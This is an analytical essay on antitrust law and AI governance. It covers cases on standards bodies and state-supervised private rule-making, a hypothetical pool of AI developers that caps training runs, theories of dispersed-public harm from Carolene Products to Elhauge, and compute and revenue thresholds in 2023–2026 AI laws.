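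Justice Byron White warned in dissent that people who help write safety codes would now risk antitrust suits. The majority replied that its ruling covered only interested parties who take part in the decision itself. A company can still present evidence to a neutral body, and many standards bodies consist of experts with no commercial stake. This works well for electrical wiring, because insurers, firefighters and academics all know something about it. It may work less well for frontier AI, where more of the expertise is inside the companies that a standard would bind.

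### What the research cooperation statute protects

Competitors who do research together have a further protection in the National Cooperative Research Act, which Congress passed in 1984 to keep fear of antitrust suits from deterring useful joint research. In 1993 Congress extended the law to joint production and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act.

A court must judge a venture covered by the Act under the rule of reason. If the members notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, anyone who later wins a lawsuit against them over conduct the notice covers can recover only actual losses, rather than triple that amount. In 2004 Congress gave similar protection to standards bodies with open and balanced procedures, but not to the companies that take part.

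The Act does not make any venture lawful, and it covers only what a venture reasonably needs. It generally excludes agreements that restrict a member's research outside the venture, unless the restriction is reasonably required to prevent misuse of confidential information or the venture's results.

### When a state backs the rules

US states often limit competition deliberately, for example by licensing doctors. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943) the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not apply to a state's own decisions of this kind. But a state cannot simply give private companies permission to break the Act. So when competitors make rules under a state law, a court has to decide whether the rules are really the state's.

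The test comes from *California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980). California required wine producers and wholesalers to file prices with the state and barred merchants from selling below those prices, but no official reviewed whether the prices were reasonable. The Court called this "a gauzy cloak of state involvement" over private price-fixing. It held that competitors gain immunity from antitrust law only if the state has clearly stated a policy of limiting competition and actively supervises how they carry it out.

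A clear policy is rarely enough, because it may leave the important details to the people who profit from them. Two later cases showed what supervision requires. In *Patrick v. Burget* (1988), doctors had judged whether a competitor should keep his hospital privileges. The Court said that state officials must have and use the power to review particular decisions and overturn those that conflict with state policy. In *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance* (1992), insurers had jointly set rates that took effect unless a state objected. The Court held that the possibility of an objection could not replace a decision by the state.

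The U.S. Supreme Court's *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015) gives the fullest account. North Carolina's dental board was a state agency, but six of its eight members had to be practising dentists elected by other dentists. When businesses without dentists began to offer cheaper teeth whitening, dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering the businesses and their suppliers to stop. It also advised shopping malls to consider evicting the businesses, which then left the market.

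State law did not say whether whitening counted as dentistry. The board could have proposed a formal rule, which a separate state commission would have reviewed, but it sent letters that no outside official checked. It then claimed immunity as a state agency. The Court rejected the claim by six votes to three, because active market participants controlled the board and nobody supervised it. Four requirements apply to any supervisor:

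1. It must review the substance of the decision, and not just the procedure behind it.
2. It must have the power to veto or change the decision.
3. It must actually make a decision. An unused power to step in is not enough.
4. It may not itself be an active participant in the market.

Whether supervision is otherwise adequate depends on the circumstances. A supervisor does not have to manage a board's daily work, but its review must give "realistic assurance" that the board's decisions serve the state's policy and not just the board members' interests.

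The fourth requirement follows from the reason for having a supervisor. Without accusing the dentists of bad faith, the Court thought that professional ethics and commercial interest can mix in ways that even the people involved find hard to separate. A supervisor with a business in the same market would have the same difficulty, so a second panel of dentists could not solve the problem. The Court had excused cities from active supervision in 1985 because they answer to voters, govern many areas of life and have no private prices to protect.

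This gives courts an unusually simple test for when review applies. They look at who makes the decision, without first requiring proof of a bad motive or a measure of the public's losses. That helps when the harm is spread across many people, such as customers who would each pay a little more for teeth whitening. The test is still vague in places. Justice Samuel Alito's dissent asked how many market participants make a "controlling number" and how active they must be. North Carolina had also warned that such a ruling would discourage professionals from serving on boards. The Court replied that states could keep their experts and add supervision.

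The active supervision requirement determines only whether state-backed rules are immune from federal antitrust law. Competitors who make a private agreement without a state policy behind it cannot get this immunity, even by hiring an excellent independent auditor with veto power.

### When federal law gives companies power over rivals

Congress can exempt an industry's rules from the Sherman Act, but the Constitution limits how much rule-making it can hand to the industry. A 1935 coal law let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal, with the agreement of unions representing more than half of its miners, set maximum working hours for every mine. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), objecting that Congress had given private competitors power over unwilling producers whose interests might be opposed to their own.

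Congress tried again in 1937, letting boards of coal producers propose minimum prices that a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld the scheme in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the producers only assisted the officials who set the prices.

Two weeks before that ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court had upheld the convictions in the gasoline case. The oil companies said that federal officials had known of their plan and encouraged it. The Court answered that officials who "winked at" the programme could not make it legal. Congress had set out a procedure for approving such plans, and the companies had not obtained approval under it. The Court added that when Congress lifts the antitrust ban, it typically requires public representatives to examine and approve what the industry does, citing the coal law as one example.

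The most recent case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research* (2025). Telecommunications carriers pay into a fund that helps make services available across the country at reasonable prices. A private company projects the fund's costs and the carriers' revenues, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the projections to set what carriers pay. *The Supreme Court — Leading Cases* (2025) recounts that a panel of appeals judges upheld this arrangement because the company was "wholly subordinate" to the FCC. The full appeals court then ruled the other way. According to SCOTUSblog, it found that Congress had given the FCC too little guidance, that the FCC had outsourced too much to the company, or at least that the two together were unconstitutional.

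The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three, and found no improper transfer of power at either step, according to Notice & Comment's *What FCC v. Consumers’ Research Means for the Future*. According to a summary by the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation, the FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can revise its projections before using them. The summary also compares the arrangement to the coal scheme of 1940. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson doubted that the Constitution contains a separate rule against private delegation, so the doctrine may not be entirely secure.

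The case only moderately supports letting AI companies draft their own limits. A company has less influence when it forecasts costs than when it proposes which products its rivals may build. The coal scheme is the closer precedent because the producers proposed the prices that would bind their competitors.

### The pool with no public supervisor

If the four AI developers sign their agreement and no legislature or agency takes part, active supervision and the limit on private delegation are irrelevant, and ordinary antitrust law applies.

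A court would probably judge the vote on a fifth developer under the rule of reason, because the members are running a real joint project. It would still look closely at who votes, since every voter in the pool already competes with the applicant. The steel companies, by contrast, had to recruit 230 people to defeat a proposal before a mixed membership. A refusal would be easier to defend if the pool published its criteria, gave written reasons and allowed an appeal to experts with no stake in the result. If the members also promised not to deal with the applicant outside the pool, that would weaken their case, as it did for the Associated Press.

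The cap is fairly easy to defend as long as it covers only the shared cluster. Twenty runs of 5% together use the whole machine, so the cap stops one member from monopolising it without reducing the total computing available to members. Anyone who wants a larger run can use other chips. Like the baker's promise, the cap is a modest restraint that helps a joint project work. If the pool qualified as joint research, the 1993 version of the research statute would guarantee review under the rule of reason, and giving notice would limit any damages to actual losses.

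The case changes if the members also promise to keep to the limit of about 1.3×10^26 operations on their own machines. The need to share a cluster could not explain a promise covering so much other compute. The research statute would probably not protect the promise either, because the promise restricts research outside the venture. Each member would save the cost of larger runs without fear of losing customers to another member's larger model.

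A court could treat this as an agreement to supply less and condemn it under the per se rule, as in the case of the Washington lawyers. The members would reply that they can still train as many smaller models as they like, so they have only agreed on a product standard, which should be judged under the rule of reason. None of these cases settles which rule would apply.

Winning it might not help the members much. Their main justification would be that competition pushes each of them to build dangerous systems too soon, which is essentially the engineers' argument. They would need to show a benefit to competition, and a cap on size has no obvious one. A cap that protected the public could therefore be illegal, even if the members were sincere. A common safety test would be easier to defend, because its results could help customers compare models.

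The four developers would still have lawful options. Each could adopt its own limit without promising the others anything. All four could present evidence to a neutral standards body. They could also lobby together for a law imposing the limit on the whole industry, provided they did not agree to apply it among themselves before the law passed.

### The pool with a public supervisor

Suppose a state passes a law that allows AI developers to agree on limits to training runs for safety, and tells an agency to review those limits. The law would probably count as a clear policy, since the agreements it allows would directly reduce competition. A law that merely encouraged developers to cooperate on safety might be too vague.

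The agency would have to examine this particular cap. It might ask why the members chose a limit so far below the largest known training run, and how much money it would save them. It would need the power to raise, lower or reject the limit, and would have to issue a decision. If the cap took effect automatically after 30 days and nobody at the agency had read the filing, the members would be in the same position as the title insurers.

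Immunity would cover only what the agency had approved. If the agency approved a cap for the shared cluster and the members privately extended it to their own machines, the extension would not be immune. A refusal to admit the fifth developer would also need its own review, because approving the pool's general admission rules would not be enough if the agency could not overturn a particular vote.

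Finding qualified reviewers could be difficult. An agency run by engineers on leave from the four members would raise the same concern as the dental board. The agency could take evidence from the members' engineers, but people without a current stake in the market would have to make the decision. Former employees might qualify if they had given up their shares and had not been promised a job to return to.

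A national limit would more naturally come from Congress. A federal official's private encouragement would protect the developers no more than it protected the oil companies, so they would need a statute. If the limit was to bind the fifth developer against its will, the statute should leave the final decision to a public agency. The four members could propose 5% and 60 days, as the coal producers proposed prices, but a law that made their vote binding on everyone else would resemble the one the Court struck down in 1936.

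Even full supervision does not guarantee a good decision, because courts applying the test ask whether a decision is truly the state's, not whether it is wise. An agency told to protect the public might reject a cap that did little for safety, while one told to protect local AI companies might approve the same cap because it held back newcomers. If the cap were approved, the members could still be immune from federal antitrust law.

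## 1938 to 1994: minorities, dispersed majorities and who needs protection

An agency reviewing the pool's cap would have to know whom it was supposed to protect. US judges and law professors have debated a similar question since 1938, when the Supreme Court suggested that some minorities might need more judicial protection than other people. Their theories concern how courts should review laws, so they apply to private AI developers only by analogy.

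### A ban on cheap milk

Milnut was a mixture of condensed skimmed milk and coconut oil. It was cheap, safe to drink and slow to spoil, according to SCOTUSblog, and the dairy industry lobbied Congress to ban its shipment between states. Congress did so in the Filled Milk Act of 1923, which declared skimmed milk with any added fat other than milk fat "injurious to the public health" and a fraud on the public.

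Prosecutors charged the Carolene Products Company with shipping Milnut, a filled milk, across state lines. According to the National Constitution Center, the company replied that the law was meant to protect established milk producers. The company lost in the Supreme Court's *United States v. Carolene Products Co.* (1938). Justice Harlan Fiske Stone wrote in the opinion that judges should presume that a law about ordinary business has facts to support it, and should overturn it only if they can find no rational basis for it. Two congressional committees had concluded that filled milk was generally harmful as a substitute for real milk and made fraud easy. Stone thought it was up to Congress to decide whether honest labels would have been enough.

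The evidence for the ban was probably weaker than Stone made it sound. The political scientist Robert Lowry Clinton writes that congressional investigators had found that filled milk was a problem only when sellers passed it off as real milk. In *The True Story of Carolene Products* (1997, first published in 1987), Miller treats the Act as special-interest legislation that took a cheap food from consumers, many of them poor, to benefit dairy farmers.

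A federal trial court held the Act unconstitutional in 1972, after the ban had lasted 49 years. *Constitutional Faces* (Blackman, 2012) quotes the judge's observations that most states by then allowed properly labelled filled milk, and that the dangers of cholesterol in animal fat had been almost unknown when Congress passed the ban. The ban had cost each person who would have bought Milnut a little money at a time, while ridding dairy producers of a cheaper competitor.

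### The three paragraphs of footnote 4

Lawyers remember the case for its fourth footnote, in which Stone listed laws that might deserve less trust from judges than the milk ban. Each of its three paragraphs covers one kind:

1. Laws that appear to break a specific prohibition in the Constitution, such as those in the Bill of Rights.
2. Laws that restrict the political processes by which people can normally get a bad law repealed. Stone's examples included limits on voting, on spreading information, on political organisations and on peaceful assembly.
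3. Laws directed at religious, national or racial minorities. Stone suggested that prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities" might stop ordinary politics from protecting them, and might therefore call for "more searching judicial inquiry".

Stone wrote that the Court did not need to decide now whether the laws described in the footnote's second and third paragraphs deserved stricter review. Law & Liberty's *About Those Strange Citations at the End of Footnote 4* calls those paragraphs dictum, or remarks not needed to decide the case. Only four of the nine justices joined that part of the opinion. Two took no part in the case, and Strauss's *Is Carolene Products Obsolete?* notes that Justice Hugo Black joined everything except the part with the footnote.

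The footnote became famous because it gave judges a way to defend their power. The Court had recently lost a long fight over economic laws, and critics could ask why unelected judges should ever overrule a legislature. Judges have a good answer when a law was made by shutting people out of politics, because they can claim that overturning it repairs democracy.

The footnote would not have helped people who wanted to buy Milnut. They could vote and speak freely, and they faced no prejudice. Yet, as Law & Liberty notes, the only precedents Stone cited on failures of the democratic process concerned economic policy. In one of them, *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the Court stopped Maryland from taxing a national bank. In the other, decided earlier in 1938, Stone had observed that a state law lacks the usual political check if its burden falls mainly on people outside the state. Farmers outside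 Illinois had the same problem with Chicago's grain elevators.

The footnote is about courts reviewing laws. It does not cover a company that refuses to rent out its chips, or four companies that agree to limit their training runs, because constitutional rights in the United States mainly restrict governments. Its reasoning could still influence a legislature deciding which private decisions need review.

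### Ely's theory of blocked politics

The legal scholar John Hart Ely turned the footnote into a general theory in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980). He thought judges should mostly leave the choice of values to elected representatives, but should step in when those in power block the channels of political change, or when representatives systematically disadvantage a minority out of hostility or prejudice. Ely compared this role to antitrust enforcement, which corrects a market that has broken down but does not dictate its prices.

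Prejudice matters in this theory because it leads legislators to divide people into "we" and "they", exaggerate the danger that "they" pose and overlook what the two groups have in common. A law based on that distorted view deserves less trust even if everyone could vote for the legislators who passed it.

Ely described American constitutional development as moving steadily away from limits on majority rule. *The New Countermajoritarian Difficulty* questions that view. If he was too optimistic, majorities may need help too. But his theory gives a court little reason to help someone who overpays by $20 a year, can vote and faces no hostility.

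### Ackerman's reply

Ackerman (1985), in *Beyond Carolene Products*, accepted that judges should correct unfair politics but thought that the 1938 footnote often picked out the wrong groups. He began with majorities, which the footnote does not mention. Suppose an all-white legislature bans interracial marriage in a state where black people vote as often as white people. The law would be alarming if black people were 12% of the electorate. If they were 75%, it would be even clearer that something had gone wrong, because a democracy is supposed to serve the majority's basic interests.

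Minorities are supposed to lose some of the time in a democracy. To decide whether one loses too often, Ackerman would compare it with an imaginary group of the same size that had no special difficulty making political deals. A group with 12% of the population could expect to win fairly often, but one with 0.01% could expect very little even if everyone treated it fairly. A court concerned only with fair bargaining would therefore have little to correct in the smaller group's case.

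He then distinguished two terms that lawyers had tended to treat as one. A group is discrete if outsiders can easily identify its members, and anonymous if they can't. It is insular if its members deal with one another often, for example in their own churches, schools and businesses, and diffuse if they don't. The table shows how he classified four groups in 1985.

| Group | Discrete or anonymous | Insular or diffuse |
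|---|---|---|
| Black Americans | Discrete | Insular |
| Women | Discrete | Diffuse |
| Gay people | Anonymous | Somewhat insular |
| Poor people | Relatively anonymous | Diffuse |

Insularity helps a group organise. Members who see one another every day are more likely to see the group as part of their identity, so they may give it $25 to show commitment, without expecting the money to change a law. Neighbours notice who refuses to contribute. The group can spread news through its own institutions and choose leaders members already know. If its members also live close together, they may decide elections in 20 or 30 congressional districts. Ackerman pointed to US tariffs and farm subsidies, which well-organised local interests had won at the expense of a diffuse majority.

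Being easy to identify can also help a minority organise. Ackerman borrowed an idea from the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1970 that people who can easily leave a bad situation are less likely to complain about it. Black Americans could not avoid prejudice by hiding their race, so they had more reason to join a protest. Gay people in 1985 could stay silent about being gay, so an organiser had to persuade each member to accept the risks of being open about it.

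Ackerman admitted that intense prejudice can cancel these advantages. If other legislators would rather lose a bill than accept a minority's votes, it hardly matters how well the minority is organised. This was still an issue in 1984, when he counted 21 black members of the House of Representatives, up from two in the early 1950s. They made up about 5% of the House, while black Americans were nearly 12% of the population.

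Ackerman still wanted judges to protect racial and religious minorities, but on the ground that the Constitution forbids certain reasons for making a law, so that their protection would not depend on being politically weak. He recommended that judges who wanted to make political bargaining fairer give more attention to groups that are "anonymous and diffuse". His main examples were poor people, women and gay people. Applying his argument to consumers of an AI product extends it, but they fit the description well, since most could not name ten others and have no reason to think of themselves as a group.

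### Why 200 million people may do nothing

Ackerman's account of organising draws on the economist Mancur Olson, whose book *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why people with a common interest often fail to pursue it. Suppose, for example, that a decision by four AI companies costs each of 200 million users $20 a year and earns each company $500 million. In total, the users lose $4 billion and the companies gain $2 billion.

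Suppose also that a $20 million campaign would certainly reverse the decision. Every dollar spent would save the users as a group $200 in the first year, but no single user would spend $20 million to save $20. A contribution of 10 cents from each user would pay for the campaign. Yet a user who doesn't contribute will still save $20 if enough others pay, and if too few pay, one more contribution will not make up the shortfall. Either way, each user saves money by not contributing, which economists call free riding.

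For a single company, spending $20 million to defend the decision is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than four percentage points, because 4% of $500 million is $20 million. This is true even if the other three companies contribute nothing. A user who spends just $1 would have to raise the chance of reversing the decision by five percentage points to break even.

In *Does Interest Group Theory Justify More Intrusive Judicial Review?* (1991), Elhauge gives two further reasons why large groups do badly. It is harder to find their members, agree on what each should pay and notice who has not paid. They also tend to face determined opponents. If a tax gives $100 each to 80% of the population and creates no new wealth, it must cost the other 20% $400 each, so each member of the smaller group has four times as much at stake.

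Voting is a partial remedy, because a large group has more votes. But an election settles many issues at once, and few people would choose a candidate because of $20 a year. Users have even less influence over a private agreement, since they do not elect the companies' managers.

Large groups do sometimes organise. Olson thought that an association could fund lobbying by selling services to its members, and a politician may take up a neglected cause. Elhauge accepts that altruism and ideology bring some people into politics even when it is not in their self-interest. The theory therefore shows why a dispersed public is likely to be under-represented, but not that it always will be.

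### Komesar's two biases

A legislature can also err in the opposite direction. Suppose a rule would save 200 million users $5 a year each and cost 1,000 small data suppliers $2 million each. The users would gain $1 billion and the suppliers would lose $2 billion, but the users have far more votes. Komesar (1988), in *A Job for the Judges*, describes these two dangers as "fear of the many and fear of the few". He calls the first majoritarian bias, in which many people with a little at stake override a few with a lot at stake, and the second minoritarian bias, in which a small group gets its way at everyone else's expense.

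Which bias prevails depends largely on information and organisation. The 1,000 suppliers would be more likely to win if the users did not notice the $5. Komesar also considers what he calls a catalytic subgroup, a part of the majority with enough at stake to inform and mobilise the rest. A bank that spends $50 million a year on AI services could play this role for ordinary users, because it would have good reason to investigate a price rise that they might ignore.

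Besides identifying bias, Komesar insists on comparing the institution that has failed with the one that would replace it, and courts have very limited capacity. In 1980 the federal judiciary spent about $564 million, while Congress, the executive and the agencies spent at least $94 billion on administration, more than 160 times as much. In 1925 the ratio was about 22 to 1. Judges can examine only a tiny share of what the government does, however willing they are to intervene.

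His 1994 book *Imperfect Alternatives* extends the comparison to markets. Large numbers of people and complicated facts make every institution work less well, so the failure of one is a poor argument for another. A person who cannot follow the lobbying over an AI safety rule would probably also struggle to follow a lawsuit about it, or to judge the safety of competing products as a customer. Outside review is justified only if it would work better under these conditions than the process it replaces.

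### Elhauge's objection

By 1991 many US legal scholars had used interest-group theory to argue that judges should trust legislatures less. Elhauge accepted most of the theory for the sake of argument but rejected their conclusion.

He argued first that nobody can call a group's influence "disproportionate" without a view of how much influence it ought to have. Suppose landlords are better organised than tenants and persuade a city to repeal rent control. An economist who thinks rent control is wasteful may say the landlords have undone an earlier victory by another interest group, the tenants. A supporter of rent control will say the landlords have captured the city. They agree about who organised and how, but disagree about whether rent control is good. A judge who ruled that the landlords had too much influence would therefore be judging the policy, even if she claimed to be examining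 only the political process.

Deciding by the number of people on each side does not avoid the problem, because each member of a large majority may want something only slightly while a small minority has a great deal to lose. If the minority organises successfully, it may then protect itself from unfair treatment, and its effort is a rough sign of how much its members care.

His other main argument was that courts have similar weaknesses. A lawsuit that sets a useful precedent benefits people who did not pay for it, so a group that cannot organise to lobby will often be unable to organise to sue. Judges also make mistakes, and their review can make outcomes worse even if they are right more often than wrong. In Elhauge's example, 80 out of 100 laws are good. If judges review all 100 and are right 60% of the time, they strike down 12 of the 20 bad laws but also 32 of the 80 good ones. The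 number of good outcomes falls from 80 to 60.

More review can also protect the groups it is supposed to restrain. If every new law has to survive an expensive court challenge, a law that helps the general public may never pass, while an organised industry can afford the litigation.

### Replies to the objection

Elhauge asked when judges should overrule elected representatives. Four developers who agree on a cap were not elected, so overruling them does not override a democratic decision. This removes one objection to outside review, but Elhauge's point about comparing institutions still applies, because the reviewer may make worse decisions than the developers or come under their influence.

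Judging by his numbers, a trigger could also help, but only if it selects private decisions that are unusually likely to be bad. If it selected 100 decisions of which only 30 were good, a reviewer who is right 60% of the time would block 42 of the 70 bad ones and allow 18 of the 30 good ones, raising the number of good outcomes from 30 to 60. If all the decisions matter equally, review is worthwhile when the reviewer is right more often than the private decision-makers would have been. Neither percentage is known for agreements between AI developers, which is a reason to test a trigger on a small scale first.

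Elhauge considered a numerical trigger, under which judges would review a law's efficiency only if it harmed ten times as many people as it helped. He thought this amounted to a two-part standard, and that counting the people might be harder than judging the law. He also pointed out that inefficient laws can benefit large groups. These are good reasons to use a head count as only one part of a trigger. They are also reasons for a legislature to state which harms it cares about, so that reviewers do not have to supply their own values.

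Elhauge's criticism applies least to disclosure. One proposal he discussed would have courts interpret laws according to their stated purpose, which would force interest groups to admit what they wanted. He found this unobjectionable because it would only make political information easier to get. A public report on an AI agreement would work similarly. If the reviewer were wrong, the agreement would still stand and others could answer the report, whereas a mistaken veto might end a useful safety measure.

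In another 1991 article, *The Scope of Antitrust Process*, Elhauge argued that antitrust review should apply when people with a financial interest control the terms of a restraint on competition, but not when disinterested and accountable officials do. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in a 2015 case about North Carolina's dentists. Under this test, a reviewer can find out who made a decision without first working out how much influence the public deserved. But the test would cover many private agreements, most of them harmless, so reviewers need another way to decide which ones to examine.

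### A trigger for a dispersed public

None of these writers proposed a test for agreements about compute or training data. An inference from their theories is that a trigger designed for a dispersed public would have to ask four questions:

- **How large could the total loss be?** Review costs money and can cause delay, so a small total is not worth the trouble.
- **How much does each person lose?** The largest individual loss matters as well as the average. One customer with $50 million at stake may bring a case that helps everyone.
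- **How much would it cost to organise a challenge?** The cost includes finding out about the decision and proving what it did. It is lower if the people affected already belong to an organisation that could act for them.
- **Can people leave?** If a comparable product exists, nobody has to go on losing much more than it costs to switch.

The case for review is strongest when the total loss far exceeds the cost of a challenge, that cost far exceeds anyone's individual loss, and leaving is difficult. In the earlier example, the users lose $4 billion in total, a campaign costs $20 million, and each user has $20 at stake. If they could all move to an equally good service at a one-time cost of $5 each, their loss would be at most about $1 billion. Moving would not help if all the good services were part of the same agreement.

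Hirschman's argument implies that when exit is easy, the people who understand the problem may be the first to leave, and those who stay may have nobody to complain for them. A reviewer should therefore ask whether ordinary customers can switch, as well as whether some have done so.

The same reasoning covers risks that are hard to express in money. If a decision gives each of 200 million people an extra one-in-ten-million chance of being killed, we can expect about 20 of them to die. Nobody knows beforehand who they will be, and each person's risk is too small to justify a lawsuit. The victims' families may have very good reason to sue afterwards, but it will be too late to prevent the deaths.

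The first question is the hardest to answer in advance. A practical rule could start from facts companies already know, such as how many people use their products, how many competitors have joined the agreement and whether customers can move their data elsewhere. The authority could then roughly estimate the loss and decide whether to continue. This screening would still require some judgement, and companies would have reason to make the loss look small.

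### Users, bystanders and a missing language

If the pool's cap applies only to the shared cluster, each member can train a larger model on its own chips. Users would probably lose little, and the inquiry could end with the first question. If the members extend the cap to all their machines, better products might arrive later or not at all.

Suppose 200 million users would each have gained $20 a year from those products, or $4 billion in total, and each member saves $500 million by not building them. On these figures the agreement would easily meet the first three conditions. But suppose the cap also reduces each user's expected losses from accidents and misuse by $25 a year. Each user would then be $5 a year better off on balance, for a total gain of $1 billion. Nobody could know whether the cap left users worse or better off before examining the evidence. The possible $4 billion loss would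 be enough to start a review, and the possible benefit would be a reason not to suspend the cap during the review.

Users' ability to leave depends partly on whether the fifth developer can rent enough chips to offer a comparable product. If the members keep it out of the pool and also refuse to rent it chips, they make leaving harder for their own customers. A dispute about admission could therefore affect users as well as the applicant. People who don't use AI have no supplier to leave, but they may share the risks of a careless training run.

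The fifth developer might fight the cap for its own benefit, and users would gain without paying for the case. Ackerman recognised that a diffuse group can gain from deals made by better-organised interests. But this developer would probably drop the case if the members offered it a place in the pool, and the bank in the earlier example might accept a discount and say no more about the cap. If a review could start only after such a company complained, the public would depend on a company that the members could keep quiet by offering it a deal.

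Speakers of a language missing from the dataset may be better able to put pressure on the members than 200 million scattered users if 20 million of them live in one region, with their own schools, newspapers and legislators. If there are only 40,000 speakers, they may know one another well but still have too few votes and too little money to change anything. Their total loss might also be too small to meet the first condition.

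Ackerman's argument about fair bargaining would not help so small a group either. The group would have to appeal to a principle of equal treatment, and the pool's members might answer that they left the language out because they could find little text in it. A legislature that wanted to protect these speakers would need a separate rule, such as one requiring the pool to explain such an omission when a small number of people asked.

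## 2023 to 2026: size thresholds for AI models and companies

It is hard to estimate in advance how much a private decision about AI could harm the public, so legislatures have mostly chosen triggers that a company can calculate from its own records, such as its annual revenue or the number of operations in a training run. Legislatures wrote these thresholds for AI, so applying them doesn't require an analogy to the regulation of grain elevators or milk. But they designed them to identify models that might be dangerous, not companies with too much control over chips or data.

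### Counting the operations in a training run

One way to estimate the total is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it trains on, and then by six. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to predict the next token and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 200 billion × 20 trillion operations, or 2.4×10^25. If a model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, only that fraction counts.

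The other way is to multiply the maximum number of operations the chips could perform in the time by their utilisation, the share of peak speed they achieve in practice. Utilisation of around 40% is typical for a large run. This method suits outsiders, who may know how many chips a data centre has but not the size of the model.

Neither method specifies which stages of training to count. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve it in further stages such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that succeeded. California's threshold includes the computing used for later fine-tuning and modification, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. A developer that counted only the computing used for pretraining could wrongly believe it was below the threshold.

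### The thresholds and their duties

President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set the pattern for size thresholds. Its thresholds were 10^26 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster, roughly the peak speed of 50,000 H100 chips in 8-bit arithmetic. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) recounts that companies had to report training runs, test results, clusters and large computing jobs for foreign customers, and describe their security.

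The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets a threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, though it can argue that its model is an exception. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

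The Commission can also designate a model below that line, using criteria in the Act's Annex XIII. These include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the dataset, benchmark results and the number of registered users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A popular model does not qualify automatically, because reach is only one of the criteria.

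California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets two thresholds. A developer whose model takes more than 10^26 operations to train must publish a high-level transparency report. If the developer also has more than $500 million in annual revenue, it must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report for each model it releases. La Nación's *Respaldada por Anthropic* gives the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident as 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent. The state can penalise a large developer that breaks its own framework, but the law sets no standard that a model must meet before release.

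According to an analysis by the California Assembly (2025), amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers, leaving a state department to send the legislature recommendations each year. The legislature knew that the thresholds might miss something, and warned in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk.

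New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to that December replaced this spending threshold with California's $500 million revenue threshold and kept the threshold of 10^26 operations for models. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has a similar law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. State bills that would have required much more have failed, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, while those that became law mostly mirror what the industry already does.

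### Federal review without a published trigger

The US government also reviews models, but without a public threshold. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a voluntary process for examining models for up to 30 days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that by early August the White House had decided to keep the framework secret, so a developer could not predict whether its next model would qualify.

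Although review was voluntary, the government could still restrict access to a model. According to LawAI, on June 12 the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from everyone. The government cited a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) reports that Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. The shutdown lasted nineteen days.

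De Mooy accepts that the tests may need to be secret, but she wants the government to publish what triggers them. Export controls on encryption worked that way for decades. Companies could look up the key length at which the rules applied, while the government's methods for assessing a product stayed classified. A draft federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would restore a public threshold of 10^26 operations. It would also override state AI laws for three years.

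### Why regulators started with compute

Ideally, a model's dangerous abilities would trigger review, but Belfield points out that developers often discover those only after training, by which time someone may already have stolen or misused the model. Developers have to plan their computing months ahead, so a compute threshold lets a regulator act before the model exists. A high threshold also spares small companies. When Belfield wrote, only a few developers could afford a frontier training run, and each did one or two a year.

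Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known version of this argument in 2024. They favoured training compute as an initial filter because it is measurable and correlates with capability, but they did not want it to be the only basis for deciding which safety measures a developer must take. De Mooy draws the same distinction with the phrase "a screen, not a definition of risk".

De Mooy lists several ways this screen can miss models it should catch. Developers can arrange their work to stay under the threshold, better algorithms can produce the same abilities with fewer operations, and inexpensive work after pretraining can add abilities without adding much to the operation count. Caputo (2025) had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing laws around larger pretraining runs just as companies turned to other methods, such as letting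 a model reason for longer before it answers.

Belfield explicitly assumes that more computing will keep driving progress, and concedes that the paper's proposals would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly.

### Thresholds for companies

Thresholds can also be based on a company's revenue or spending. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 for regulating the largest developers as companies, with spending on AI research as one possible trigger. A company makes many decisions that affect the safety of all its models, such as how it guards them, how it uses them internally and whether it listens to worried employees. A rule that applies model by model may not cover these decisions. It also has to be rewritten whenever developers find a new way to build models, whereas a company that spends billions of dollars on AI research will probably keep doing so when methods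 change.

Financial thresholds also have defects. A well-funded laboratory could build a very capable model before it has any revenue. If a law counts all revenue rather than only revenue from AI, a company could reach a $500 million threshold by selling shoes. Measuring spending on AI research avoids both problems, but a company has some freedom to decide what counts as AI research.

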